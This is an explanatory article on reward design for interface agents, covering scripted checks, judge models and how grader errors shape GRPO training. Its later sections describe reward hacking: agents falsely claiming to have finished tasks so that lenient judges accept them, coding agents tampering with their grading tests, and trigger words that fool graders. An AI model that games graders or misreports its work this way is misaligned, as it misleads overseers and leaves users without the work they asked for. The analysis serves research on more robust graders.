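# The trade-off between reliability and scale in rewards for interface agents

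## Interface agents and the rewards they learn from

An interface agent is an AI model that carries out tasks on a phone, browser or desktop computer by operating its graphical interface, meaning the windows, buttons and menus that people use. These systems are also called GUI (graphical user interface) agents or computer-use agents. They are appealing because an agent that works from the screen can in principle use any software that a person can. Ordinary automation connects programs through programming interfaces, but *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that much software has none, including older business systems in finance and healthcare.

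OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for developers, describes the loop in which an agent works. The developer's program sends the model a task, and the model returns one or more actions, such as clicking at certain coordinates or typing some text. The program runs the actions in order and sends back a screenshot of the updated screen. This repeats until the model returns no more actions. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* likewise gives Claude models screenshots and control of a mouse and keyboard. A trajectory is the record of one attempt, including the screenshots, the actions and any text the agent wrote. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports trajectories ranging from around a dozen steps on phones to a hundred on desktops.

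These agents have improved quickly. Hu and colleagues cite a score of 42.5% on OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 desktop tasks, as a milestone for the open UI-TARS agents of 2025. Dong (2026), in *OSWorld-Pro*, reports a score of 83.4% for Claude Opus 5.

### What the screen leaves out

A user might ask an interface agent to "move Friday's dentist appointment to Monday at 10:00 and email the change to Sam." Someone watching the agent work would probably see a calendar with a new block on Monday morning, then a mail window, then the inbox again. The agent would appear to have succeeded, but the watcher would have seen only part of what determines whether it did.

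Hu and colleagues use a formal model called a partially observable Markov decision process. In this model, the software has a true state at every step, which includes application memory, files, databases and network connections. The agent receives only an observation of that state, typically a screenshot, sometimes with a text description of the elements on screen. An appointment is a row in a calendar database and an email is an entry in a mail server's records, but a screenshot shows only how some of this data is displayed at one moment. The calendar may show a moved appointment before the server has accepted the change, and an email that looks sent may still be in the outbox.

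*PRORE* (Dai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives a smaller example, in which an agent must take two photos. The recorded screenshots don't show whether the camera stored both pictures, so even a human evaluator cannot tell whether the agent succeeded. The photo gallery would show this, but the agent had no need to open it. *VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) adds that identical screenshots can hide different application states, and that a screenshot cannot confirm, for example, whether there are unsaved edits.

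Full access to the state would still leave open what to look for. For the dentist task, a reasonable person might want all of the following:

- The calendar holds the appointment on Monday at 10:00 and no copy remains on Friday. An agent that creates a new event and forgets the old one has failed.
- Sam has a message that gives the new time. A draft does not count. An automatic update from the calendar program might, depending on how one reads "email the change".
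- Every other appointment is as it was.
- The agent picked the right Monday and the right Sam, and did something sensible if another meeting already filled the slot.

Editing a calendar entry for a dentist appointment does not rebook the appointment with the dentist. Hu and colleagues list scheduling among the goals that a test of the final state rarely covers fully, because such tasks also involve correct procedure and personal preferences. Vague instructions are common even when people are asked to write tasks. Sun and colleagues had annotators draft roughly 1,500 tasks, and only about 800 passed a screening that removed ambiguous, ungrounded or unanswerable ones.

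### Learning from reward

Interface agents can learn by imitating recorded human demonstrations. But a single wrong click can lead to a screen that no demonstration covered, where the agent is more likely to err again. In reinforcement learning, the agent instead attempts tasks itself, and training makes the behaviour that earned reward more likely. This requires a grader, meaning anything that turns a trajectory or a final state into a reward.

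An outcome reward depends on whether the agent has completed the task by the end, and is usually 1 for success and 0 for failure. A process reward scores single steps or intermediate goals, such as opening the right appointment before editing it. Dong's benchmark splits just over 300 tasks into more than 2,800 subgoals, and Claude Opus 5 reaches 75.7% when measured by subgoals.

Many recent systems learn through GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which scores each attempt against the average of a group of attempts at the same task. The training program resets the calendar and mailbox to the same starting point, lets the agent try the dentist task $G$ times, and collects the rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. Each attempt then receives an advantage:

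$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}(r_j - \mu)^2}$$

Here $\mu$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation. Suppose the grader accepts two attempts out of eight. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each accepted attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each rejected one about −0.58. Training makes the actions in the accepted attempts more likely and those in the rejected attempts less likely, while a penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from a reference version. If all eight attempts earn the same reward, every difference from the average is zero, so the group contributes no reward signal.

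The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that dividing by the standard deviation gives larger advantages to tasks on which the attempts nearly all succeed or nearly all fail. Some researchers have proposed dropping the division, but that would put less weight on hard tasks where a rare success is worth learning from.

Two features of the method matter for the choice of grader. First, with a plain outcome reward, every step of an attempt shares the same advantage, so a pointless detour in a successful attempt is reinforced as much as the click that solved the problem. Process rewards are an attempt to fix this. Second, $r_i$ is whatever the grader returned. If the grader accepts an attempt that left the Friday appointment in place, that attempt gets the same +1.73 advantage as a real success.

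### Three families of grader

*OS-Themis* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sorts the rewards in use into rule-based rewards, trained critics and general models that act as judges. Most of the literature follows some version of this division.

A scripted check is code that inspects the software's state after an attempt and returns success or failure by fixed rules. For the dentist task, it might query the calendar database for the appointment on both days and search the sent mail for Sam's address. Some scripts give partial credit. *GUI-GENESIS* (Cao, Ran and colleagues, 2026) describes one for ordering a beef burger without onions that can give half the reward for the right burger with the onions left on. Scripted checks take little compute and always give the same verdict on the same state. They are usually precise, though a rule can reject a valid result that its writer did not foresee. Qian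 (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, audited 150 trajectories that public benchmarks had scored as failures and found 15.3% of those verdicts wrong.

A judge model is a general-purpose language or vision-language model prompted to decide whether a trajectory succeeded. It receives the instruction and some or all of the screenshots, so a new task needs no new code. The judge has to guess at anything the screenshots omit. Judges also tend to be lenient. Sun and colleagues tested 27 models and found a shared bias toward accepting failed runs in which the agent had declared the task complete.

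Developers adjust the weights of trained reward models on labelled trajectories or steps so that the models predict success or progress. These models can be much smaller than the best judge models. Sun and colleagues trained two on nearly 100,000 judgments of trajectories and report results comparable to those of commercial judges, at 30 to 60 times lower cost than the most capable ones. Li and colleagues say that, in general, the training data for such models is expensive to build and the models generalise poorly to software unlike that in the data.

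Hu and colleagues arrange the reward families as a pyramid. Rule-based rewards form the base and provide precision. Learned rewards sit in the middle and provide dense signals, meaning feedback at many points in an attempt. Judge models are at the top. They have the widest reach over tasks that no rule can express, but they risk hallucinated verdicts. The pyramid is useful but rough, because the survey's list of contributions puts learned rewards after judge models, and most of its examples of learned rewards score whether a click landed on the right element, which is much narrower than grading a whole task. How a reward model for whole trajectories balances precision and generality probably depends more on its training data than on its family.

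### From benchmark scripts to model-based evaluators

The earliest of these environments, World of Bits (2017) and MiniWoB++ (2018), were small sets of synthetic web pages where agents could learn simple interactions by trial and error. Later benchmarks used realistic software and hand-written checks. WebArena (2023) runs its own copies of websites and uses scripts to check changes in their databases. OSWorld (2024) inspects side effects such as altered files, and AndroidWorld (2024) queries the phone's internal databases.

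People wrote these scripts to measure agents, and a few hundred tasks can be enough for a benchmark. Dai and colleagues put the number of hand-engineered checks at more than 116 in AndroidWorld and 150 in Windows Agent Arena. They argue that each check takes too much labour for this approach to provide rewards for large-scale training.

In 2024, DigiRL and WebRL instead used AI models to judge whether agents had completed their tasks. DigiRL, which trained agents to control phones, used a vision-language model. WebRL trained a separate outcome reward model to judge web trajectories from their final states. It also generated new practice tasks from the agent's failures, which would have been hard if a person had needed to write a check for each one. Hu and colleagues say the period of AI evaluating AI in this field began with these two systems.

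### What reliability and scale mean

Reliability covers two properties, and a grader can have one without the other. The first is a low error rate on ordinary attempts, meaning that the grader seldom accepts a failure or rejects a success. Researchers measure it by comparing the grader's verdicts with trusted labels on a fixed set of trajectories. However, these labels often come from scripted checks, which can themselves be wrong. Sun and colleagues found that the best judge models disagree with existing benchmarks' own scripts on roughly a quarter of desktop verdicts, but one cannot tell from this figure whether the judge or the script was wrong.

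The other property is resistance to exploitation by an agent trained against the grader. Training favours whatever earns reward, so over many thousands of attempts it can find weaknesses that an ordinary test set misses. Reward hacking is behaviour that earns reward from the grader without accomplishing the task. On the dentist task, an agent might learn to end by confidently stating that it has moved the appointment and told Sam, if such statements raise its reward.

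The clearest evidence that a grader's accuracy on labelled answers differs from its resistance to exploitation comes from mathematics. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared programs that grade language models' answers. Rule-based graders were more than 99% precise on one strong model's answers, but across the datasets they recognised only 86% of correct answers on average. Model-based graders recognised more. Some graders with extra training scored higher still on labelled answers but were easier to exploit during reinforcement learning. In separate tests, empty characters or garbled text could fool graders that write out their reasoning. Grading a calendar is a different problem from grading an equation, but these results are a good reason not to judge a grader by its test-set score alone.

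Agents can also exploit scripted checks. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) reports that some coding agents looked up the published fix for a bug or tampered with the tests used to grade them.

Scale also has several parts, the first of which is human labour per task. A scripted check requires someone to write and test code for each new task. A judge model needs almost none of this work, but people must still test how reliable it is. For example, labelling the 1,019 trajectories in Sun and colleagues' benchmark took roughly 800 human hours, or about 47 minutes for each trajectory kept.

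Scripts are also limited in range, since no amount of labour will produce one for some tasks. *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an instruction to draw a picture, where the acceptable results are unbounded. A script that reads the software's state also cannot grade an old recording when that software is no longer running.

Each verdict also requires computation. A training run with 1,000 tasks, eight attempts at each and 100 passes through the set needs 800,000 verdicts. At an assumed price of one cent each, they would cost $8,000, and at 30 cents, $240,000. A script that reads a database costs very little by comparison. A slow judge can also delay training, because the next update has to wait for its verdicts.

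### Why the two tend to conflict

The Qwen Team describes a similar tension for coding agents. It distinguishes scalability, faithfulness to what the user wanted, and robustness under training, and argues that most existing methods achieve only two of the three. It counts tests as scalable because proposed changes in public code repositories often come with tests written by the same author, and an automated pipeline can turn a change and its tests into a training task. Interface tasks such as rescheduling a dentist appointment don't come with tests, so for interface agents the most precise kind of grader takes the most work to extend.

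A precise check requires knowledge of the particular task and access to hidden state. The person who writes the script for the dentist task has usually also set up the test calendar, so they know which entry is the dentist's, which address is Sam's and where the mail program stores sent messages. Little of this knowledge applies to the next task. Wan and colleagues point out that each new application needs its own parser, code that extracts the relevant facts from the application's internal data, and that the parser can break when the application is updated. On live websites, the correct answer can change, as when a task asks for the head of a company and the company appoints someone new.

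Researchers often have no access to an application's state. Cao and colleagues worked with small applications inside the Chinese platform WeChat, where outsiders cannot read the state of the production systems. For training on the real applications, they therefore used a commercial vision-language model to provide the reward.

A judge model given only an instruction and screenshots lacks both task-specific knowledge and access to the software's state. Because it needs neither, it can grade almost any task, but it has to infer from a picture of the inbox whether Sam's email was sent. Reliability and scale tend to conflict in this way, though supplying the missing knowledge or access may weaken the conflict. Cao and colleagues had a model rebuild applications as small programs whose state a script can read. Wang and colleagues, like Dai and colleagues before them, send a second agent into the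 live software after the attempt to look for evidence, which takes extra computation for the verdicts that need it.

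## How grader errors change what the agent learns

On the dentist task, a grader can wrongly reject an attempt that moved the appointment and told Sam, or wrongly accept one that didn't do both. Recall (ρ) is the share of real successes that the grader accepts, and the false-positive rate (α) is the share of real failures that it accepts. A perfect grader has ρ = 1 and α = 0. The harm depends partly on these two rates and partly on whether the agent can learn to cause the errors.

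### The size and direction of the update

Li and colleagues work out the simplest case in an appendix. Suppose the agent succeeds with probability $p$. The grader accepts a success with probability ρ and a failure with probability α, so the average reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[r] = p\rho + (1-p)\alpha = \alpha + (\rho - \alpha)\,p$$

Training adjusts the model's weights, θ, in the direction that raises this average. The α at the front doesn't depend on the weights, so it drops out of the gradient:

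$$\nabla_\theta \mathbb{E}[r] = (\rho - \alpha)\,\nabla_\theta p$$

On the right, $\nabla_\theta p$ is the update that a perfect grader would produce. An imperfect grader's average update is this one multiplied by ρ − α. With ρ = 0.8 and α = 0.2, it points in the same direction but is 60% as long. If the grader accepts failures as often as successes, the average update is zero. If it accepts failures more often, training makes the agent worse.

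An agent trained with a grader that gets a fifth of its verdicts wrong still learns the right thing on average, provided the grader accepts every kind of failure at the same rate. Real graders often accept some kinds of failure more often than others.

### Precision depends on how often the agent succeeds

Precision is the share of accepted attempts that are real successes. Bayes' rule gives

$$\text{precision} = \frac{p\rho}{p\rho + (1-p)\alpha}$$

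If an agent succeeds in 10% of 1,000 attempts, it produces 100 successes and 900 failures. A lenient grader that accepts 80% of successes (ρ = 0.8) and 20% of failures (α = 0.2) rewards 80 successes and 180 failures, for a precision of 31%. A strict grader with ρ = 0.7 and α = 0.02 rewards 70 successes and 18 failures, for a precision of 80%. The strict grader misses ten more successes, but most of the attempts it rewards succeeded. Once the agent succeeds half the time, precision rises to 80% for the lenient grader and 97% for the strict one.

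A judge's precision on a benchmark is therefore a poor guide to its precision in training unless the agent's success rate is similar in both. Li and colleagues tested judges on 700 successful and 709 failed trajectories. Their best configuration reached a precision of 92.8% and a recall of 82.3%, which imply a false-positive rate of about 6%. If recall and the false-positive rate stayed the same for an agent that succeeds on one attempt in ten, precision would fall to about 59%.

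Designers can often trade recall for fewer false positives. If a change lowers recall ρ by δ and the false-positive rate α by Δ, precision rises when ρΔ > αδ, which is easy to satisfy when α is small compared with ρ. The difference ρ − α rises only when Δ > δ, a stricter condition. One of Li and colleagues' comparisons meets both conditions. Adding a stage that audits the evidence before the verdict cut recall from 88.4% to 82.3%, while the implied false-positive rate fell from about 15% to 6%. ρ − α rose only slightly, from 0.74 to 0.76, but at a 10% success rate precision would rise from 40% to 59%. Li and colleagues warn against pushing recall too low, because rewards then become rare and the updates more erratic.

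### What GRPO does to the errors

In the plain gradient above, only ρ − α affects the average update. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group, which makes the balance between the two kinds of error matter too. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed this case. They call ρ − α by its statistical name, Youden's index, and show that in large groups the average advantage of a success exceeds that of a failure by

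$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{A} \mid \text{success}] - \mathbb{E}[\hat{A} \mid \text{failure}] = \frac{\rho - \alpha}{\sigma}, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{q(1-q)}, \qquad q = \alpha + (\rho - \alpha)p$$

Here $q$ is the share of all attempts that the grader accepts. At a 10% success rate, this gap is 3.33 for a perfect grader, 2.40 for the strict grader above and 1.37 for the lenient one. Even a grader with a recall of only 0.5 and a false-positive rate of 0.02 has a gap of 1.91, which is larger than the lenient grader's although its ρ − α is smaller (0.48 against 0.60). At a 50% success rate, its gap is 1.09 and the lenient grader's is 1.20, so strictness helps most when the agent usually fails.

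The sign of ρ − α still determines the direction of learning. Rad and colleagues predict that the agent improves when ρ − α is positive, drifts when it is zero and gets worse when it is negative. They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 10,239 Python programming problems in groups of eight attempts. A program ran each attempt against tests and then flipped some of the verdicts at random. They ran each setting five times, for 1,410 training steps per run. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8% of the 594 held-out problems on the first try.

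| Recall ρ | False-positive rate α | ρ − α | Held-out problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The bottom row is striking. A grader only slightly worse than a coin toss destroyed nearly all of the model's ability.

The two middle rows have the same ρ − α, but the grader that missed 70% of successes did better than the one that accepted 70% of failures. Rad and colleagues link this to their formulas for late training, but those formulas predict the opposite, with the remaining error shrinking faster when the grader misses no successes. The standard deviation in the gap explains the result better. At the untrained model's average success rate, the large-group formula gives a gap of 1.56 for the grader that misses successes and 0.68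 for the one that accepts failures. In groups of eight the difference is smaller, about 0.75 against 0.60, because the grader that misses successes rejects every attempt in 73% of groups, and the agent learns nothing from those groups.

*The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) found the same asymmetry at much lower error rates in a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO. Wrongly rejecting 10% of correct answers lowered average accuracy over six benchmarks and three runs from 48.4% to 47.8%, while wrongly accepting 10% of incorrect ones lowered it to 46.8%.

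It is less clear whether noise only slows learning or also lowers the final result. In Rad and colleagues' theory, training with a grader with ρ − α = 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps but reaches the same final success rate. Their runs were too short to test this. The predicted result also changes when training includes a penalty for drifting from a reference model, as it often does. The agent then settles where the reward and the penalty balance, and a noisier grader weakens the reward's effect, so the final success rate is lower.

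### False positives in small groups

Interface agents are slow to run, so groups tend to be small. Li and colleagues used four attempts per task. Suppose all four attempts at the dentist task fail. A perfect grader rejects them all, so the group has no effect. With α = 0.1, the grader has a 34% chance (1 − 0.9⁴) of accepting at least one. If it accepts exactly one, a quarter of the group passes, as in the earlier GRPO example, and that failure gets an advantage of +1.73.

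Cutting the grader's false positive rate, α, to 0.02 lowers the chance of at least one false positive in a group of four failed attempts from 34% to 8%. This matters most on hard tasks, because an agent that succeeds 10% of the time fails all four attempts in 66% of groups. Some training methods discard groups in which all rewards are equal, but they keep a group of failures if the grader wrongly marks one as a success.

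If false positives fall on failed attempts at random, the updates they cause go in no consistent direction and mostly cancel over many groups. Learning is then slower and more erratic. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, show that this effect also depends on how errors fall within a group. They trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems. In one condition they flipped every verdict in a randomly chosen share of groups, and in another they flipped the verdicts on randomly chosen individual attempts.

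Flipping every reward in a group reverses the sign of every advantage in it. If this happens to 20% of groups, their updates cancel those of another 20%, leaving 60% of the original update on average. At that rate, the model's score late in training stayed within about one point of the 89.0% it reached with clean rewards, though the loss could be almost three points given the uncertainty. Flipping the rewards of 10% of individual attempts did more damage, lowering the best score from 90.0% to 86.4%, but this result comes from only two runs.

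Real graders probably don't reverse every grade in a group. A script that looks for Sam's message in the wrong folder would reject every attempt at the dentist task, which leaves the group with no training signal. A judge that misreads one screenshot out of four does more harm.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of grader errors and finds that random errors mostly slow learning. In one study, a Qwen model trained with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions scored 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. But a Llama model in the same study collapsed when 30% were flipped. At that level ρ − α was still 0.4, and the theory predicts only slower progress. Of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. These results are therefore a poor basis for choosing a safe noise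 level for interface agents.

### Correcting for known error rates

If the designers of a training run know ρ and α, they can try to correct for the grader's errors. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested two corrections in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. They trained language models on mathematics with a grader that accepted 10% of incorrect answers (α = 0.1) and 80% of correct ones (ρ = 0.8).

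The backward correction replaces each reward $r$ with an estimate of the true one:

$$\hat{r} = \frac{r - \alpha}{\rho - \alpha}$$

An accepted attempt now gets 0.9/0.7 = 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.1/0.7 = −0.14. Real successes average 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1, and failures average 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 = 0, as they would with a perfect grader. However, if ρ − α is only 0.1, dividing by it multiplies every difference between rewards by ten, including differences due to chance.

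The forward correction instead sets how strongly training pushes towards or away from each attempt. With recall ρ = 0.8, an accepted attempt gets the weight 1 − ρ = 0.2 and a rejected one gets −ρ = −0.8. Real successes then average 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0, and failures average 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7, so on average the agent learns only by moving away from failures. This method avoids the division and needs only an estimate of recall.

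Neither correction works if its values simply replace the original rewards in GRPO. Both are linear transformations of the original reward, and GRPO removes any such transformation when it subtracts the group average and divides by the standard deviation. With one accepted attempt in a group of four, the corrected rewards of 1.29 and −0.14 give advantages of +1.73 and −0.58, the same as the original rewards do. Cai and colleagues therefore skip the normalisation within the group and pass their values directly to the later stages of the method.

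Both corrections did better than uncorrected training in these experiments and came close to training on clean rewards. But when the error rates are constant, the uncorrected gradient already points in the right direction on average. The corrections instead change the size of the update relative to the penalty for drifting, and they remove GRPO's normalisation. None of the five conditions in the main comparison used uncorrected rewards without normalisation, so removing it may account for part of the improvement.

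Cai and colleagues estimated a rule-based checker's recall during training by having a small judge model recheck a random 10% of the answers the checker had rejected. Suppose the checker accepts 100 answers and rejects 400, and the judge overturns 4 of the 40 rejections it sees. That suggests 40 missed successes and a recall of 100/140, or 71%. The method assumes that every answer the checker accepted was correct. This may be reasonable for a strict script, but if a lenient judge did the original grading, a sample of the accepted answers would need checking too.

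With this estimate, the forward correction improved average accuracy by 1.4 to 2.4 points over the rule-based rewards across four models. All four models did worse with the judge model alone as the grader than with the rules. The largest, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, improved from 25.2% accuracy to 29.6% with the judge and 41.1% with the rules. In a separate count on 500 problems, the rule-based checker rejected 52 correct answers and accepted no incorrect ones, while a model-based verifier rejected 81 correct answers and accepted 168 incorrect ones.

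Another experiment made recall depend on how the model formatted its answer. The grader recognised 95% of correct answers in standard formats but only 55% in others, and it accepted 20% of wrong answers regardless of format. Uncorrected training lowered average accuracy from 20.3% to 17.6%, although the simple theory predicts slower improvement when ρ − α is positive, as it was here for every format. The corrected runs reached 31.2% and 31.9%. Noise can also damage abilities that training did not target. After uncorrected training on noisy mathematics rewards, a Llama model's score on a set of school science questions dropped from 73.9% to 43.9%, while training on clean rewards left it unchanged.

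### Errors the agent can learn to cause

Gupta and Joshi distinguish random from systematic errors. A random error depends on nothing about the attempt except whether it succeeded. A judge model that gives different verdicts when run twice on the same screenshots makes errors that are at least partly random. A systematic error depends on some other feature of the attempt. If the judge tends to treat a closing message such as "I've moved the appointment and emailed Sam" as evidence of success, attempts that end this way have a much higher false-positive rate than attempts that end with an admission of failure.

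There is then no single α. The average depends on the mix of failures the agent produces, and training changes that mix.

As a toy example, suppose the agent does the dentist task in 10% of attempts, falsely claims to have done it in 5%, and fails honestly in 85%. The grader accepts 80% of real successes, 90% of false claims and 2% of honest failures. Because false claims are rare, the average α is about 7% and ρ − α is 0.73, so the grader initially looks good.

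Suppose each round of training multiplies each behaviour's share by $e^{a}$, where $a$ is the rate at which the grader accepts that behaviour, and then rescales the shares to total 100%. Rad and colleagues derive an update of this form for training that penalises large departures from the current behaviour.

| Round | Real success | False claim | Honest failure | Average reward | Average α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
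| 0 | 10% | 5% | 85% | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 50% | 41% | 9% | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 42% | 58% | under 1% | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 21% | 79% | under 1% | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| 40 | 4% | 96% | under 1% | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Real success rises fivefold in the first few rounds of training, because both it and the false claim earn far more than the honest failure. After that, the false claim displaces real success. The average reward rises throughout, so someone watching only the reward would think training was going well. This is reward hacking, and it happens here even though the grader's initial error rates look good.

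In the toy example, training eventually favours whichever behaviour the grader accepts most often, even if that behaviour is rare at the start. A type of failure can therefore replace real success only if the grader accepts it at a higher rate. If the grader accepted only 70% of false claims, they would still spread early on, when most attempts earn nothing, but real success would later replace them. A real agent is more complicated. False claims may be easier to learn than the task itself because they take fewer steps, but if the agent never makes any, training cannot reinforce them.

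Controlled experiments fit this account quite well. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) trained models with graders that accepted wrong answers containing a trigger word. Gupta and Joshi report that when "python" always earned a reward, accuracy on simple arithmetic tasks fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a clean grader. A grader that rewarded answers opening with "Certainly" left accuracy stuck at 64.3%. When the "python" trigger worked 80% of the time, one model began to collapse, then started to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, the model didn't exploit the trigger and learned almost normally. In the toy example, too, a failure can spread for a while before declining if the grader accepts it less often than success.

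When the trigger always works, right answers and triggered wrong ones earn the same reward, because the grader accepts both every time. The toy update would leave their relative shares unchanged. In Rad and colleagues' fuller model of GRPO, behaviours with equal rewards compete, and the one most common at the start takes over. That could explain a collapse if the trigger word is easier for the model to produce than the right answer.

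Some systematic errors are confined to particular tasks, so the agent can't trigger them elsewhere, and these tend to do gradual damage. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaced reference answers with the model's own wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi report an average loss of 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong and 9.8 points when all of them were. The forward correction failed even with the true error rates, and two techniques for stabilising training did no better than plain GRPO. The paper also argues that some earlier evidence of robustness came from labels that were assumed to be wrong but were correct.

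Cai and colleagues acknowledge that their correction leaves a bias if a grader's errors depend on features of the attempt other than success, and that this bias grows with the link between those features and what the agent is learning to do. According to Gupta and Joshi, nobody has tested either correction against false positives that a model can learn to trigger, and there is no theory of such errors under GRPO comparable to Rad and colleagues' theory of random ones.

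Measuring α before training isn't enough either, because the agent's failures may become more convincing as it improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a grader that, without reference answers, rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's, so α rose from 0.32 to 0.83. That study compared fixed models, so a similar rise during training is likely but unproven.

A common response to an unreliable judge is to ask it several times and take the majority verdict. This works well against random errors. If a judge is wrong 20% of the time and its errors are independent, a majority of five verdicts is wrong about 6% of the time. But the judge in the toy example accepts a false claim with probability 0.9 each time it looks, so a majority of five accepts that claim 99% of the time. The majority also accepts real successes more often, 94% of the time instead of 80%, but the false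 claim is still the better way to earn reward.

Using several different judge models helps less than you might expect, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges together provided only about as much information as two independent ones. If Sam's email is still in the outbox and no screenshot shows the outbox, all nine judges lack the evidence that it hasn't been sent.

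## Writing scripted checks of the software's state

A script can detect that Sam's email is stuck in the outbox by reading the mail program's files. But someone must first decide where the script looks and what it accepts as success, and a mistake in either decision can affect every attempt at the task.

### How to build a check

Every attempt has to begin from the same known state, or the script cannot identify what the agent changed. *AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues, 2024) resets the phone's clock to 15:34 on 15 October 2023 before each task, so words like "tomorrow" always refer to the same date. It also adds "noise", such as other calendar events that the agent should leave alone. For the dentist task, a developer might set the clock to Wednesday 4 March 2026, put the dentist appointment on Friday at 14:00 among a dozen other events, and add both a Sam and a Samira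 to the contacts.

Next, the developer chooses the evidence that will show whether the agent did the task. It can be a database row, a file, a system setting or the address of the page open in a browser. Rawles and colleagues prefer stored data, because superficial changes to the interface affect what the screen displays but not what is stored. Where stored data is impractical to read, they inspect the elements on the screen, as with a timer that the agent should set but not start. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) sometimes needed reverse-engineering tools to reach stored data, for instance to decrypt account details in the mail program Thunderbird.

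The script also has to read the evidence at the right moment. For the dentist task, it should wait until the mail program has finished sending. OSWorld's scripts can save an open document before inspecting it, so an agent that did not save its work may still pass.

The developer can then write the condition. Here is a check for the dentist task in pseudocode:

```
setup:
    restore the saved machine
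    clock    = Wed 2026-03-04 09:00
    calendar = dentist (Fri 2026-03-06 14:00) + 12 other events
    contacts = Sam <sam@example.org>, Samira <samira@example.org>
    before   = copy of calendar and sent mail

check(after):
    visits = events in after.calendar with "dentist" in the title
    moved  = exactly one visit
             and its start is Mon 2026-03-09 10:00

    new_mail = messages in after.sent that are not in before.sent
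    told     = exactly one new message
               and its only recipient is sam@example.org
               and its text contains "Monday" and "10:00"

    untouched = all other events are the same as in before.calendar

    return 1 if moved and told and untouched, else 0
```

The check finds the appointment by its title and ignores its database identifier, so the agent can either drag the old entry to Monday or delete it and create a new one. Requiring exactly one appointment with that title catches an agent that leaves a copy on Friday.

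The check can still reject correct attempts and accept wrong ones. Suppose an agent moves the appointment correctly and writes to Sam, "The dentist is now on 9 March at 10 am." The check rejects this attempt because the message contains neither "Monday" nor "10:00". Another agent moves the appointment and writes, "Are you free on Monday at 10:00?" The check accepts that attempt, although the message doesn't tell Sam anything about the dentist.

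Accepting more date and time formats can fix the first mistake, but a check that accepts a bare "10" might also accept "100". *TimeWarp* (2026), an environment for web agents, avoids this by matching only whole words and numbers, though such a rule could still match the "10" in "10:30".

The second mistake is harder to fix, since no list of words reliably separates a message that announces a change from one that asks a question. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a successor to OSWorld with much longer tasks, uses a judge model for judgments of this kind, including whether an email suits its context. The judge model fills in a yes-or-no checklist. The developers first test each prompt on correct results and on incorrect ones that are easily mistaken for correct. Judge models' answers determine 11.53% of the benchmark's total score and never more than half of the score for a single task.

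The "untouched" condition tests for side effects. Without it, an agent could clear the whole calendar, add the dentist appointment for Monday and pass. The check still covers only the calendar and the sent mail, so an agent that deleted old messages from the inbox would also pass. Comparing the entire disk before and after wouldn't work, because programs constantly write logs and temporary files, so the developer has to choose what must stay the same.

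A script can also give partial credit. One AndroidWorld task asks the agent to create a note and text its contents to someone, and the score is the average of two checks. Under this scheme, an agent that moves the appointment but forgets Sam would earn 0.5. But GRPO's normalisation can erase the difference between half a success and a full one. If one attempt in a group of four earns 0.5 and the rest earn nothing, its advantage is +1.73, the same as if it had earned 1. If one of the other attempts succeeds fully, the half-finished attempt gets only +0.30 and the full success gets +1.51.

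### The labour behind three benchmarks

AndroidWorld has 116 task templates across 20 apps. Each template fills in random names, dates or messages, so its script has to work for any of these values. Two of its checks resemble the two halves of the dentist task. One searches for a calendar event with the right details, and the other searches the phone's message database for a given number and text. Six volunteers with programming skills worked through the tasks, which exposed over 30 bugs that were then fixed. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) points out that AndroidWorld has no automated procedure that tests all the random combinations in advance, so some may still be impossible to complete.

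OSWorld describes each task in a configuration file that names a "getter" and an evaluator. The getter retrieves the evidence, such as a finished spreadsheet, and the evaluator tests it, for example, by comparing it with a reference file. The 369 tasks use 134 evaluation functions. Xie and colleagues report that nine computer science students spent about 1,800 hours over more than three months on the benchmark, or nearly five hours per task. Setting up each task's starting state took about one hour, and writing and examining its check took about two. Much of the rest went into finding tasks and double-checking them.

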